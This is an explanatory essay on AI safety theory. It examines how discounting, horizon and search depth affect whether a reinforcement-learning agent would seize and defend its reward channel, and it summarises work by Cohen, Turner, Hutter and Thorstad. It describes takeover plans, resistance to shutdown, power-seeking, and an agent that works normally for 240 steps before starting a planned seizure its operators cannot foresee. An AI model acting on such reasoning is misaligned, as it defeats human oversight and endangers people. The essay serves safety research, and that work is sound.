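# Planning horizon, discounting and search depth as limits on plans to seize reward

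## The argument that an agent would seize its reward, and where limits on planning enter

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns how to act from a numerical score called its reward. A long-standing worry is that a capable agent could earn the most reward by taking over the machinery that delivers it and then defending that machinery against interference. Whether an agent would do this depends partly on how far ahead it looks, which three quantities describe. The *horizon* is the number of future steps whose rewards count in the agent's objective. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. The *search depth* is the number of steps ahead that a planner simulates before it must estimate the value of what follows.

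At each step the agent receives an observation and a reward and takes an action, which can change what it observes and earns later. Its *policy* is the rule that picks the action. Reward is what arrives at a single step, while *value* is the total the agent can expect from some situation onward. For a policy π and a starting state s,

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots \mid s\right],$$

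where $R_k$ is the reward k steps on and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is an average over everything that might happen under the policy. At γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later than another counts for about 35% as much. An agent with a fixed horizon of H steps adds up the first H rewards and ignores the rest. In both cases the agent ranks actions by value, so it will accept a poor reward now if the step leads somewhere that pays well enough within the future it counts. Some agents also have a *model*, which predicts what will follow from an action. For them, planning means comparing courses of action inside the model before taking any.

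In a working system, some physical process has to produce the reward, which textbook problems treat as a given part of the environment. This process is the *reward channel*. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, count among its parts the program that computes the reward, the sensors that feed the program, and sometimes a way for the user to revise the program. Tampering with the channel differs from exploiting a badly written scoring rule because the tamperer changes the scoring itself. In a well-known animal case, rats with an electrode implanted at the brain's pleasure center pressed the button that stimulated it and forgot to eat and sleep. The rats' button was within reach, though, and nobody was trying to take it away. A *seizure plan* is a sequence of actions by which an agent takes lasting control of its reward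 channel. It usually has many steps, and only the last ones yield reward.

### From an ambiguous signal to a fortress

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives the most explicit version of the argument that an agent would seize its reward. Its thought experiment starts with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, reporting how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. The paper assumes the box is never wrong, to set aside the faults that real measures would have. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Nobody can give the agent a finished model of the real world, so it has to learn for itself which actions raise the number.

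Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. Reward may equal the number on the box (the box model, which Cohen calls "distal") or the number the camera sees (the camera model, which Cohen calls "proximal"). The models predict the same rewards as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, so more data collected under that condition can't distinguish them.

The agent can decide between the two models by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which rules out the box model. No experiment can rule out the camera model, at least in its general form, because the agent only ever observes rewards that the channel has sent.

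In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen considered whether designers could stage the paper trick themselves during training and tell the agent that those rewards do not count. Suppose they press a button to mark a reward as void. A slightly longer camera model, on which reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button, then fits the data as well as before, and the button becomes part of the channel. Cohen left open the possibility that designers might add enough such complications to make the camera model too complex for the agent to give it much weight, and he wanted people to investigate this.

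An agent that has settled on the camera model will choose actions that put a 1 in front of the camera. Holding up a piece of paper with a 1 on it would work briefly, but the operators would notice and switch the agent off, which is a bad result for an agent that counts rewards far into the future. In reply to the suggestion that the agent would just edit the memory cell that stores its reward, Cohen similarly argues that the edit would gain it little unless it could also stop people from undoing the change. The argument therefore ends in a takeover, because smaller interventions invite a shutdown and the agent does better if the operators cannot respond.

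An agent that gains control of its reward still has to keep it. In their summary for general readers in The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter list asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans among the things that might damage the camera. If the agent could cut the chance of losing its reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million, it would do so, and its objective includes no penalty for the energy used. Cohen and Hutter conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would leave humans none of the energy they need to grow food.

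### The six assumptions

In a companion essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen restates the assumptions on which the conclusion depends:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent generates hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human does.
2. An advanced agent that plans under uncertainty probably understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.
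3. The agent probably has no large built-in bias against the hypothesis that its goal concerns the physical signal, as compared with the goal its designers had in mind.
4. An experiment to separate those two hypotheses costs little according to either of them.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical argument that rules out some achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough set of actions.
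6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal one in a game, if winning is possible at all.

Cohen does not regard these assumptions as certain. A chess program probably violates Assumption 3, because "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler model than one containing the Earth, a computer and a memory cell that records wins. Cohen has also designed a theoretical agent that violates Assumption 2. In an appendix, Cohen concedes that Assumption 4 also requires the experiment to be possible. An agent that stops receiving rewards, and whose model includes that fact, can never run the experiment. Cohen still expects such an agent to hedge between the two hypotheses by protecting a 1 in front of the camera while also raising the number on the box.

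Assumption 1 faces a different objection. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has argued that capable training methods do not necessarily produce policies best understood as optimizing the reward function. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes this caveat in a footnote. Cohen replies by imagining an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it must use the early rounds of each game to learn what produces the score and the later rounds to produce it, and Cohen sees no other way to describe this than as deliberately optimizing reward. The reply works well for agents that must discover their goal as they go, but it is weaker for a system trained on a narrow task. Cohen accepts that such a system might do the task well without reasoning about where reward comes from.

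### Where the argument needs a long view

The planning horizon enters the argument through the description of the agent, since none of the six assumptions mentions time. Cohen's essay describes an agent "planning over the long-term" toward a goal in an unknown environment. In the interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen said that the plausibility of the whole pattern of behavior depends on the agent "having fairly long time horizons".

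Cohen connects this point to Assumption 4. A *myopic agent* considers only the reward from the present step or a short fixed window when choosing each action. If the paper experiment takes one step, it uses a fifth of a five-step window but a negligible share of a million-step window.

This probably understates the horizon's effect. Suppose the five-step agent could run the experiment without giving anything up, and learned that the camera determines its reward. It would still have no reason to begin a takeover whose benefits arrive long after those five steps. It might well hold up the piece of paper if doing so raised its reward within five steps. A short horizon therefore discourages the seizure plan much more than it discourages tampering that raises reward immediately.

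Cohen treats myopia as a real exception to the argument. In the essay's attack on other safety research, Cohen claims to refute all the main proposals from OpenAI and DeepMind except those that are essentially versions of myopic agents and those that keep an agent close to imitating humans. Cohen and colleagues also discuss myopia as a possible remedy, along with their concerns about it. But Cohen doubts that developers will choose it. In the essay's deliberately optimistic tally, Cohen gives a 30% chance that Assumption 4 fails for at least 30% of the extremely advanced agents people run, and a 3% chance that it fails for at least 90% of them. Cohen assumes here that developers want long-term planning, so these figures are not estimates of how often myopia would work.

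Later, in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued that "long-term planning agents" in general, not only reinforcement learners, have an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control. They proposed that developers should not be permitted to build such agents if they are sufficiently capable.

### Valuing a plan and finding it

In The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter suggested a possible ban on agents that "plan over the long term with extensive computation" in environments that include humans. An agent can have either of these properties without the other. Planning over the long term concerns which rewards count, while extensive computation concerns how many courses of action the agent can examine and how far it can follow each one.

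The horizon and the discount factor affect whether an agent would *value* a seizure plan, that is, whether its objective gives the plan a higher total than ordinary work. Search depth affects whether the agent would *find* the plan, that is, whether its search or learning ever produces the plan as a candidate and scores it correctly.

The literature often treats the existence of a plan to seize reward and the agent's ability to find that plan as the same thing. Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental goal as an event that the agent can cause and that increases the reward it observes. But the right sequence of actions may be available to an agent whose search never reaches it. They acknowledge this gap, remarking that such goals will matter mainly for systems capable enough to use them, but they decline to specify how capable a system must be. Cohen's argument has a similar gap. Assumption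 5 concerns whether a scheme for taking over exists. The argument relies on the words "sufficiently advanced" for the claim that the agent would discover the scheme, so an agent with a small search budget may fall outside it.

An agent with unlimited computation and a perfect model can still reject a plan to seize its reward solely because of its objective. If that objective is the sum of the next five rewards, the agent can correctly predict every consequence of a thousand-step seizure plan, but it will rank the plan below ordinary work because the payoff comes after those five rewards.

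In a discussion with Hear This Idea, Cohen considers whether moderately superhuman AI systems could guard us against a stronger one. These guards have long planning horizons and would intervene in their own reward if they could. They fail to do so only because they are not clever enough to work out how. Cohen worries that the stronger agent would offer to run a program that takes over and secures maximal reward for all of them, if they raise no objection. The guards could not have devised this plan themselves, but accepting it takes almost no search.

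Given the same offer, the five-step agent has nothing to gain unless the takeover yields reward within five steps. An agent that would value the takeover but can't find a plan for it is held back only until it gets one from another agent, a text it reads or a larger search. Getting the plan in any of these ways doesn't give the five-step agent a reason to follow it, as long as its objective really is as short as its designers intended and the reward would come later than that.

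### A running example

A simple model makes both questions precise. An agent can do ordinary work forever and receive a reward of r per step, with r between 0 and 1, or it can try to seize control of its reward channel. The attempt takes n preparatory steps, each with a reward of b, and then succeeds with probability p. If it succeeds, the agent receives 1 per step from then on. If it fails, the operators shut the agent out and it receives 0 per step.

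| Steps | Ordinary work | Seizure that succeeds | Seizure that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to n | r | b | b |
| n + 1 onward | r | 1 | 0 |

Usually b is smaller than r, because preparation takes time away from the task. An agent that could prepare unnoticed while working at full speed would have b equal to r. The example leaves out the continuing effort of guarding the channel, which belongs with the calculation of when the whole plan is worth carrying out.

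The horizon and the discount factor determine how much weight the bottom row of the table gets, while search depth determines whether a planner's simulation reaches that row. If the simulation stops at step n, it contains only a run of b's, and whether the planner attempts the seizure depends on its *value estimate*, the learned or built-in guess at the reward available from that point on.

Cohen imagines operators who never give a reward above 0.9. With r = 0.9, the agent gains 0.1 per step if it succeeds in seizing its reward and loses 0.9 if it fails.

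## When seizing and guarding reward is worth the cost

Whether a gain of 0.1 per step repays n steps of preparation depends on how much weight the agent gives to the time after step n. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, describes this weight with a *discount function*, which assigns a number γ_t, zero or positive, to each time step t. The numbers must have a finite sum. Leike's reason for discounting is technical: a plain sum of rewards that runs forever may be infinite, and then it can't rank one policy above another. Write Γ_t for the total weight from step t onward. The *effective horizon* for a small fraction ε is the least number of steps that leaves no more than that fraction of the weight beyond it:

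$$H_t(\varepsilon) = \min\{k \mid \Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t \leq \varepsilon\}.$$

An agent with a fixed finite horizon and 100 steps left has a 5% effective horizon of 95 steps. Under geometric discounting, the usual choice, the weight at step t is γ^t. The share of weight left after k steps is then γ^k, and the effective horizon is log ε / log γ, rounded up to a whole number. This does not depend on t, so the agent always looks the same distance ahead, whereas under some other weightings the distance grows as t increases.

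There is no correct value of ε. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, uses one half, which gives an effective horizon of about ln 2 / ln(1/γ). He also uses a related measure, 1/(1−γ), which he calls the quasi-horizon. For γ = 0.95 these are roughly 14 and 20 steps, and Hutter remarks that such an agent will not plan farther than about 10 to 20 steps ahead. With ε at 5%, the same agent has an effective horizon of 59 steps. These numbers describe how the discount weight is spread over time, but whether the agent would carry out a particular long plan also depends on how much reward it would give up to do so.

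### The break-even point

Suppose for now that the attempt in the running example is certain to succeed, so that n steps at b lead to 1 per step forever. Ordinary work, at r per step, is worth r/(1−γ) in total, and seizure is worth

$$\frac{b(1-\gamma^n)+\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}.$$

Seizure therefore wins when

$$\gamma^n > \frac{r-b}{1-b}.$$

The left side is the share of the agent's total weight that falls after the preparation. The right side is the reward lost in each preparatory step, r − b, as a fraction of the increase from b to 1 when the plan succeeds. This fraction determines which ε matters, and the longest worthwhile preparation is one step shorter than the effective horizon for that ε.

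With r = 0.9 and b = 0.8, the right side is one half, and the longest worthwhile preparation is 6 steps at γ = 0.9, 68 at 0.99 and 692 at 0.999. Hutter's effective horizon also uses a fraction of one half, so it is almost exactly the right guide here. The 5% effective horizon at γ = 0.99 is 299 steps, more than four times too long. An agent can give some weight to rewards 200 steps away and still reject a plan that raises its reward only from then on, because the reward lost during those 200 steps outweighs the later gain.

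The 5% figure can also underestimate how long an agent would prepare. If the agent loses a thousandth of a point per preparatory step instead of a tenth (b = 0.899), then with γ = 0.99 it would accept up to 459 steps of preparation.

| γ | Longest worthwhile preparation, b = 0.8 | With b = 0.899 | With b = 0.8 and a 95% chance of success | 5% effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 43 | 3 | 29 |
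| 0.99 | 68 | 459 | 40 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 692 | 4,612 | 405 | 2,995 |

Reducing the reward lost to preparation by a factor of 100 makes the longest acceptable preparation only about seven times longer. Moving γ ten times closer to 1 makes it roughly ten times longer, however much reward is lost.

If the agent loses no reward while preparing (b = r), the right side of the condition is zero, and a plan that is certain to succeed is worthwhile at any γ above zero, however long it takes. At γ = 0.9, such a plan with 100 preparatory steps adds about 0.00003 to a total of 9, and an exact maximizer would still take it. Hutter's remark about the agent that won't plan beyond 20 steps is therefore a rule of thumb. In practice, errors in the agent's estimates would hide a gain that small. But a low γ gives much less protection when the agent can prepare while doing its ordinary work, for instance by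 collecting access rights that the job requires anyway.

Now let the attempt succeed with probability p. For p above b, the condition becomes

$$\gamma^n > \frac{r-b}{p-b},$$

and a plan with p at or below b never pays. A 5% chance of failure is enough to cut the longest preparation at γ = 0.99 from 68 steps to 40. If p is below r, the right side is greater than 1 and no γ satisfies the condition. Against operators who pay 0.9, the agent needs better than a 90% chance of success, and a longer view of the future doesn't help. A failed attempt costs the agent its pay forever, and an agent that gives the future more weight gives that loss more weight too. An agent averse to risk would want a higher p still. Cohen and colleagues discuss risk aversion as another possible remedy, again with concerns about it.

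This result depends on how harsh failure is. If a failed attempt only returns the agent to earning r per step, a 10% chance of success justifies up to 9 preparatory steps at γ = 0.99 and up to 953 at γ = 0.9999. Operators who respond to attempts with a mild correction therefore deter the agent less than they would by threatening permanent exclusion.

Giving the agent high reward also discourages seizure. If r rises to 0.99 while b stays at 0.8, the longest worthwhile preparation at γ = 0.99 drops from 68 steps to 5. But an agent that gets 0.99 for nearly everything can learn little from its reward.

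A fixed finite horizon works differently. Over H steps, ordinary work pays rH and a certain seizure pays bn + (H − n), so seizure wins when

$$H > \frac{n(1-b)}{1-r}.$$

With the example's numbers, H must exceed 2n. An agent that counts five steps could gain from a plan that takes two steps of preparation, which is perhaps enough to hold a piece of paper in front of a camera. Even if the agent loses no reward while preparing, H must still exceed n, so a finite horizon, unlike discounting, can rule out a plan that sacrifices no reward. If the end date is fixed, H is the number of steps left, so a plan worth starting early on stops being worth starting later.

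### Steps and clock time

Discounting applies per step, and a step can last one frame of a video game or a whole day for a program that orders stock once daily. Dividing a robot's time into steps looks unnatural, but Leike points out that its electronics run at fixed frequencies. A robot that acts ten times a second with γ = 0.999 has a 5% effective horizon of five minutes, and its longest worthwhile preparation in the example takes 69 seconds. That is too short to build physical defenses, but a program can copy many files and send many messages in that time, so the limit is more reassuring for some seizure plans than for others.

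An engineer can also change the horizon without meaning to. If the same robot acts 100 times a second and γ stays the same, the five-minute horizon shrinks to 30 seconds. For 95% of the weight to fall within one day at ten steps a second, the robot would need a γ of about 0.9999965.

How high designers will set γ depends on what they want the agent to do. Hutter points out that for every effective horizon, some task needs a longer one. Five steps are enough for tic-tac-toe but far too few for chess. This is a standing reason to raise γ, but there are also reasons to lower it. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand studied how the discount factor affects the balance between systematic error and sensitivity to the particular data the agent has seen. Their results support the idea that a shorter planning horizon might be beneficial, especially when the agent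 observes only part of its environment's state. Agents have this limited view in most real settings, but many of the tasks that need a long horizon also occur in those settings.

### What guarding is worth

So far the agent has kept a seized channel forever without effort. Suppose instead that at each step it has a chance h of losing the channel, after which it receives nothing. A reward k steps ahead now counts only if the agent still holds the channel by then, which multiplies its weight by (1−h)^k on top of γ^k. The value of holding the channel is therefore

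$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-h)}.$$

A risk of loss has the same effect as extra discounting. The agent's gain from reducing that risk depends heavily on how much it already discounts future reward.

| γ | Value at h = 0.001 | Value at h = 0.0005 | Gain from halving h | Highest h at which seizure beats work at r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.91 | 9.96 | 0.04 | 1 in 81 |
| 0.99 | 91.0 | 95.3 | 4.3 | 1 in 891 |
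| 0.999 | 500 | 667 | 167 | 1 in 8,991 |
| 0.9999 | 909 | 1,667 | 758 | 1 in 89,991 |

Halving the risk is worth less than a twentieth of one step's reward at γ = 0.9, but 758 steps of full reward at γ = 0.9999.

The last column assumes that the agent can seize the channel at once and with certainty. Under that assumption, a farsighted agent needs a more secure channel than a shortsighted one before seizure is worthwhile, which goes against the usual picture of the farsighted agent as simply more dangerous. An agent with γ = 0.9 would give up steady work for a channel that it expects to lose after 81 steps or a little more. An agent with γ = 0.9999 would refuse unless the chance of loss was below about 1 in 90,000 per step, because it would be risking the 0.9 per step that it expects from its ordinary work for a very long time. A high γ makes long preparation worthwhile but a poorly defended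 seizure unattractive, so the agent has reason to wait until it can defend the channel properly.

The comparison assumes ordinary work is safe. If the operators may retire the agent at any moment, work also carries a risk of loss, and the farsighted agent has less reason to hold back from seizing reward.

The same risk shortens the preparation that an agent will accept. At γ = 0.99, with the original r and b, an h of 0.001 cuts the longest worthwhile preparation from 68 steps to 9. Halving h raises it to 42. Whether a long seizure plan is worthwhile can therefore depend on how well the agent expects to guard the channel afterward.

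Cohen and Hutter expected an agent in control of its reward to reduce even a one-in-a-million risk of losing it over a million years. This is right for an exact maximizer with any γ above zero, including the agent with γ = 0.9, if guarding the reward doesn't reduce it. Once the reward is at its maximum of 1, the agent has no better use for its time, because nothing else it does can raise the reward.

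The claim is weaker when security has a cost. Suppose that guarding takes a share c of each step's reward, or that setting up the defenses carries an immediate chance c of losing everything. The arithmetic is the same in both cases. Reducing the risk from h to h′ is worthwhile as long as

$$c < \frac{\gamma(h-h')}{1-\gamma(1-h)}.$$

For the halving in the table, the limit is about 0.4% at γ = 0.9 and about 45% at γ = 0.9999. Delay widens the gap. If the defenses take 100 steps to build, the gain falls from 0.04 to about 0.000001 at γ = 0.9, but only from 758 to 679 at γ = 0.9999.

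The returns also diminish. Once h is well below 1 − γ, the agent's discounting already gives little weight to most of the future that more security would protect. At γ = 0.9999, halving h from one in a thousand adds 758, while halving it from one in a million adds 49. In the million-year case, an agent that takes one step per second at this γ would gain about three trillionths of one step's reward, so it would refuse the offer if it had to give up almost anything in return. For the agent to give up a noticeable amount of reward, γ would have to be extremely close to 1, or the objective would have to omit discounting.

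### Power and the discount factor

The running example contains one goal and one plan. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, asked how often the best policy, over many possible goals, is one that gains control over the future. They work with Markov decision processes, which consist of a set of states, actions that move the agent between the states, and here a reward attached to each state. They draw every state's reward independently from the same distribution X, find the best achievable value for each draw, and average the results. The *power* of a state s is this average, V*_avg, without the reward for the state the agent is already in and with a factor that keeps the number finite as γ approaches 1:

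$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\left(V^*_{\text{avg}}(s,\gamma) - \mathbb{E}[X]\right).$$

Power in this sense is the ability to do well at a randomly chosen goal. Both controlling a reward channel and standing at a crossroads could count as power.

Waiting reduces power. If the agent must go through ℓ steps without any choice before it reaches state s_ℓ, its power at the start is

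$$\text{POWER}(s_0,\gamma) = (1-\gamma^{\ell})\,\mathbb{E}[X] + \gamma^{\ell}\,\text{POWER}(s_\ell,\gamma).$$

The calculation of power has the same form as the seizure calculation, with the average reward in place of b. Suppose rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, and the final state offers a choice of three places to stay forever. The final state's power is 0.75, the expected best of three draws. The power 68 steps earlier is 0.63 at γ = 0.99 and 0.5002 at γ = 0.9. With no choice, it would be 0.5. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, three lasting options after a one-step wait are worth more than two immediate ones only if γ is above 2/3.

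They also prove that in a deterministic environment, some reward function has a best action that depends on the discount factor γ exactly when the agent can face a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. If that choice never arises, a greedy policy is optimal at every γ. The free seizure plan is similar, since the agent gives up no reward to carry it out.

As γ approaches 1, the set of best policies for any given reward function eventually stops changing. Turner and colleagues call the policies in this final set *Blackwell optimal*. The length of a preparation does not affect whether these policies include it. In one small environment with a shutdown state and ten other places to end up, 10/11 of reward functions have Blackwell optimal policies that avoid shutdown. The fraction stays the same if the agent must act to prevent shutdown, however complex the action is. But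 this result concerns the limit as γ approaches 1. At a fixed γ, as in the seizure example, a preparation can take too long to be worthwhile.

Another of their theorems covers every γ strictly between 0 and 1 but needs a stricter condition. One action must open up a relabeled copy of everything that another action makes possible, plus something more, and the agent must have no other way into either region. The action with the extra options then leads to more power and is more often optimal.

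A low γ therefore doesn't remove the tendency toward power, but it affects which options count. At γ = 0, if actions have predictable results, the most powerful next state is the one with the most immediate successors. Turner and colleagues suggest that greedier optimal policies might tend to accumulate short-term power, while Blackwell optimal ones accumulate long-term power. In one of their examples, the move that gains power at a γ near 0 loses it at a γ near 1. They do not prove a general tendency for greedy agents, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that myopic agents are harmless. A greedy agent has no use for defenses that only help later, but it could prefer a position with many controls within reach, and one of those might be part of its reward channel.

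A low γ can also reverse the tendency to keep options open. In a small environment built by Turner and colleagues, with γ = 0.12 and rewards skewed toward high values, the best route has about a 91% chance of passing through a state that leaves the agent no choices rather than the alternative, which leaves it one.

The discount factor γ also does not determine the incentives by itself. Given a reward function and its optimal policies at one discount factor, Turner and colleagues can choose any other discount factor below 1 and construct a reward function that has the same optimal policies there. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes this as a way to transfer incentives across discount rates. Something similar could happen by accident in the seizure example. If designers reward milestones such as acquiring resources or access, they raise b. A shortsighted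 agent may then carry out a plan that it would never have started for the final payoff alone.

### Objections to reading the theorems as predictions

Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal in realistic tasks, and that their results do not prove that a superintelligent agent would seek power. Their theorems assume a finite environment that the agent observes fully, with rewards that are independent across states. They give an example of a state that is powerful only because of two actions among an astronomical number, actions that a real agent would almost certainly never find.

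*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) examines a later version of the work, which counts relabelings of the rewards instead of drawing them independently. One of Thorstad's main objections is that the argument for catastrophe needs agents that would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, and showing that agents tend to keep their options open or avoid shutdown proves much less. He notes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it. Turner's thesis partly answers this objection with a lower bound on the strength of the tendency. The more power is at stake, the larger the proportion of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking. But this is still a count of settings, which leaves open how much power any one agent would seek.

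Thorstad makes similar criticisms of an older model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in which the agent adds up utility over a finite number of steps without discounting. Even if the agent gives some weight to the state of a region, it will strip the region of resources when the gain elsewhere is large enough. Because the agent values later utility as much as earlier utility, the model can't show how the result would change for a shortsighted agent.

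Thorstad also objects to the counting argument. Designers choose reward functions for a purpose, so he argues that the proportion of all possible reward functions that favor power is poor evidence about the ones they will choose. His best example is Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering it, at every discount factor. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see these states as much the same, but that gives up the counting argument. Accepting the conclusion instead would mean that adding such a network is an easy way to make agents harmless.

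This is a serious problem for any argument that agents avoid shutdown because shutdown is only one state among many. It is a much smaller problem for the seizure threshold, which doesn't involve counting reward functions. The threshold assumes that the agent's goal is already the reward that comes through the channel, and depends only on whether taking the channel would bring in more of that reward.

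Thorstad also objects that the agent in these models is clever enough to overpower humanity, yet the models represent it with simple reinforcement learning and give it little or no moral understanding or motivation. Thorstad adds that some of the threats have easy technical fixes. The objection about motivation does apply to the seizure example, because a strong aversion to taking control from people would make seizure less attractive to the agent, and neither r nor b includes that aversion.

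A more direct challenge to the threshold is Turner's objection, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, that training need not produce a policy that optimizes reward. A note added later to the essay limits the argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly according to the rewards it earned. In these methods γ is a training setting, so the threshold describes the trained system's behavior only if its policy pursues reward and discounts future reward by the same γ.

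## Discounting that changes over time

With a constant γ, an agent that rejects a 100-step seizure plan on its first step will still reject it on its millionth, unless the rewards or the odds change. Other ways of weighting the future don't have this property. The economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed geometric discounting in 1937, stressed that its assumptions were arbitrary, and Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, point out that it was chosen because it was tractable. Geometric discounting can represent a constant risk of dying at each step, but someone still has to pick γ, which sets a time scale. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, wanted an agent that could work in any environment. No time scale is the obvious choice for such an agent, so he compared several alternatives to geometric discounting.

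### Horizons that grow with age

A *fixed lifetime* counts every reward equally up to a final step m, so the horizon shrinks as the agent ages. Designers seldom know m in advance, because how long they run an agent often depends on how well it performs. A *moving window* covers the next H rewards, so the horizon stays the same as the agent ages.

*Power discounting* gives the reward at step t, counted from the start of the agent's life, the weight

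$$\gamma_t = t^{-\beta}, \quad \beta > 1.$$

The total weight from step t onward is then roughly t^(1−β)/(β−1), which makes the effective horizon

$$H_t(\varepsilon) \approx \left(\varepsilon^{-1/(\beta-1)} - 1\right)t.$$

Because the part in brackets does not depend on t, the horizon is a fixed multiple of the agent's age. With β = 2 and ε = 1/2, the multiple is 1, so an agent that has run for 1,000 steps looks about 1,000 steps ahead. Hutter finds this appealing because people of age k usually plan for no more than perhaps the next k years.

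| Discounting | Weight of the reward at step t | Steps that hold half the remaining weight, at age t |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | 1 up to step m, then 0 | Half of the steps left |
| Moving window | 1 for the next H steps, then 0 | H/2 at every age |
| Geometric | γ^t | ln 2 / ln(1/γ) at every age |
| Power, β = 2 | 1/t² | About t |
| Near-harmonic | 1/(t ln² t) | About t² |
| Universal | 2^(−K(t)) | Grows faster than any computable function |

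In the last row, K(t) is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the number t. No algorithm can compute K in general, so universal discounting is a theoretical ideal. Hutter still favors it because designers who want a greedier agent can get one by making later rewards smaller. He was unsure whether the choice of horizon would be marginal or central to planning in AI.

The choice of discount weights strongly affects whether seizure is worthwhile. In the running example, with r = 0.9 and b = 0.8, the plan beats ordinary work when more than half of the remaining weight falls after the preparation. The weights 1/(t(t+1)), which are nearly 1/t², add up to exactly 1/t from step t onward. The share left after n steps of preparation is then t/(t+n), which exceeds one half when the agent's age t is greater than n. A 100-step plan therefore does not beat ordinary work until step 101,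 even though the agent's goals and abilities stay the same throughout. If preparation lowers reward by a thousandth of a point per step instead of a tenth, the agent will accept a preparation almost 100 times as long as its age.

Starting the 100-step plan at step 101 beats ordinary work, but the best time to start is step 241. The agent's early steps carry the most weight, so it gains by earning full reward during those steps and preparing later, when losing a tenth of a point matters less. An exact maximizer would work this out at step 1 and intend the seizure from the beginning. Its operators would see 240 steps of ordinary work and could not tell from that record what it would do at step 241.

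Under power discounting, the length of a step no longer affects how far ahead the agent looks in clock time. A fast robot and a slow one both have a horizon about equal to the time they have been running.

Designers may want an agent's planning horizon to grow for a reason unrelated to seizing reward. An agent that discounts geometrically stops exploring at some point because the benefits of further knowledge would arrive too late to count, so it can settle permanently on an inferior option. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, give this as one reason to let an agent become more farsighted with age.

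### Time consistency

An agent whose weights change might abandon its own plans. To find out when this happens, Lattimore and Hutter write d^k_t for the weight that an agent at step k gives to the reward at step t. They call a scheme of weights *time consistent* if, in every environment, the same policies are optimal at every k. They prove that this holds exactly when, for each k, there is a positive number α_k such that

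$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^1_t \quad \text{for all } t \geq k.$$

For discounting to be consistent over time, the ratio between the weights of any two future dates must never change, though the agent may scale all its weights up or down together. Fixed lifetimes and power discounting meet this condition because the weight of each date stays the same. If the weights depend only on the delay between now and the reward, geometric discounting is the only consistent scheme. Robert Strotz first proved this for continuous time in 1955.

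Raising γ as the agent ages would also lengthen its horizon. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* treats such an agent's successive selves as players in a game, because each new γ gives the agent a new objective. A self with a low γ might reject a long seizure that it expects a later self to attempt, and might even try to prevent it. Power discounting doesn't produce this conflict, because the young agent already approves of what the old one will do.

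Small departures from consistency cause little loss. Lattimore and Hutter bound this loss by adding up the differences between successive sets of weights, and the bound covers rounding errors in γ. By the same reasoning, an agent can cut off a consistent scheme at a large enough fixed depth without changing its behavior much.

### Planning a seizure and never starting

*Hyperbolic discounting* gives a reward d steps away the weight 1/(1 + κd), where κ sets how steeply the weight falls. Economists often use it to describe people. Miller and Yampolskiy give an example with κ = 1, in which someone can take a reward of 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday. On Monday the two rewards are worth 8 and 10, so the person intends to wait. On Tuesday they are worth 16 and 15, so the person takes the 16.

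The same reversal can postpone a seizure forever. Let the weights be 1/(1 + d)², a steeper hyperbolic form whose total is finite. Keep r = 0.9 and b = 0.8, let the preparation take ten steps, and suppose that an agent which begins it always finishes and succeeds. Ordinary work forever is worth 1.480. Starting at once is worth only 1.335, because the agent loses reward in the steps with the most weight. Working for 24 more steps and then starting is worth 1.482, more than any other option, so the agent works. One step later, it measures delays from the new step, so the calculation is the same and the best plan is again to start in 24 steps. This repeats at every step, so the agent never carries out the seizure it plans.

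The agent procrastinates only if it loses enough points by preparing. If it loses a thousandth of a point per step of preparation, starting at once is worth 1.4884, which beats ordinary work, but starting one step later is worth 1.4886, so the agent puts it off forever. If it loses half as much per step, it starts immediately. This agent's tendency to delay therefore doesn't protect against a plan that it can prepare while doing its job.

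It also depends on the agent misjudging its own future behavior. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an environment in which an agent can collect a single reward, worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. An agent with a two-step moving window always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects the reward. If it knows that its later selves will reason in the same way, it can treat them as opponents in a game and look for plans that none of them would want to break. Only two plans qualify: one in which the selves at odd-numbered steps would take the reward, and one in which the selves at even-numbered steps would. The first self prefers the second plan, so the agent takes the reward at step two and gets 2/3.

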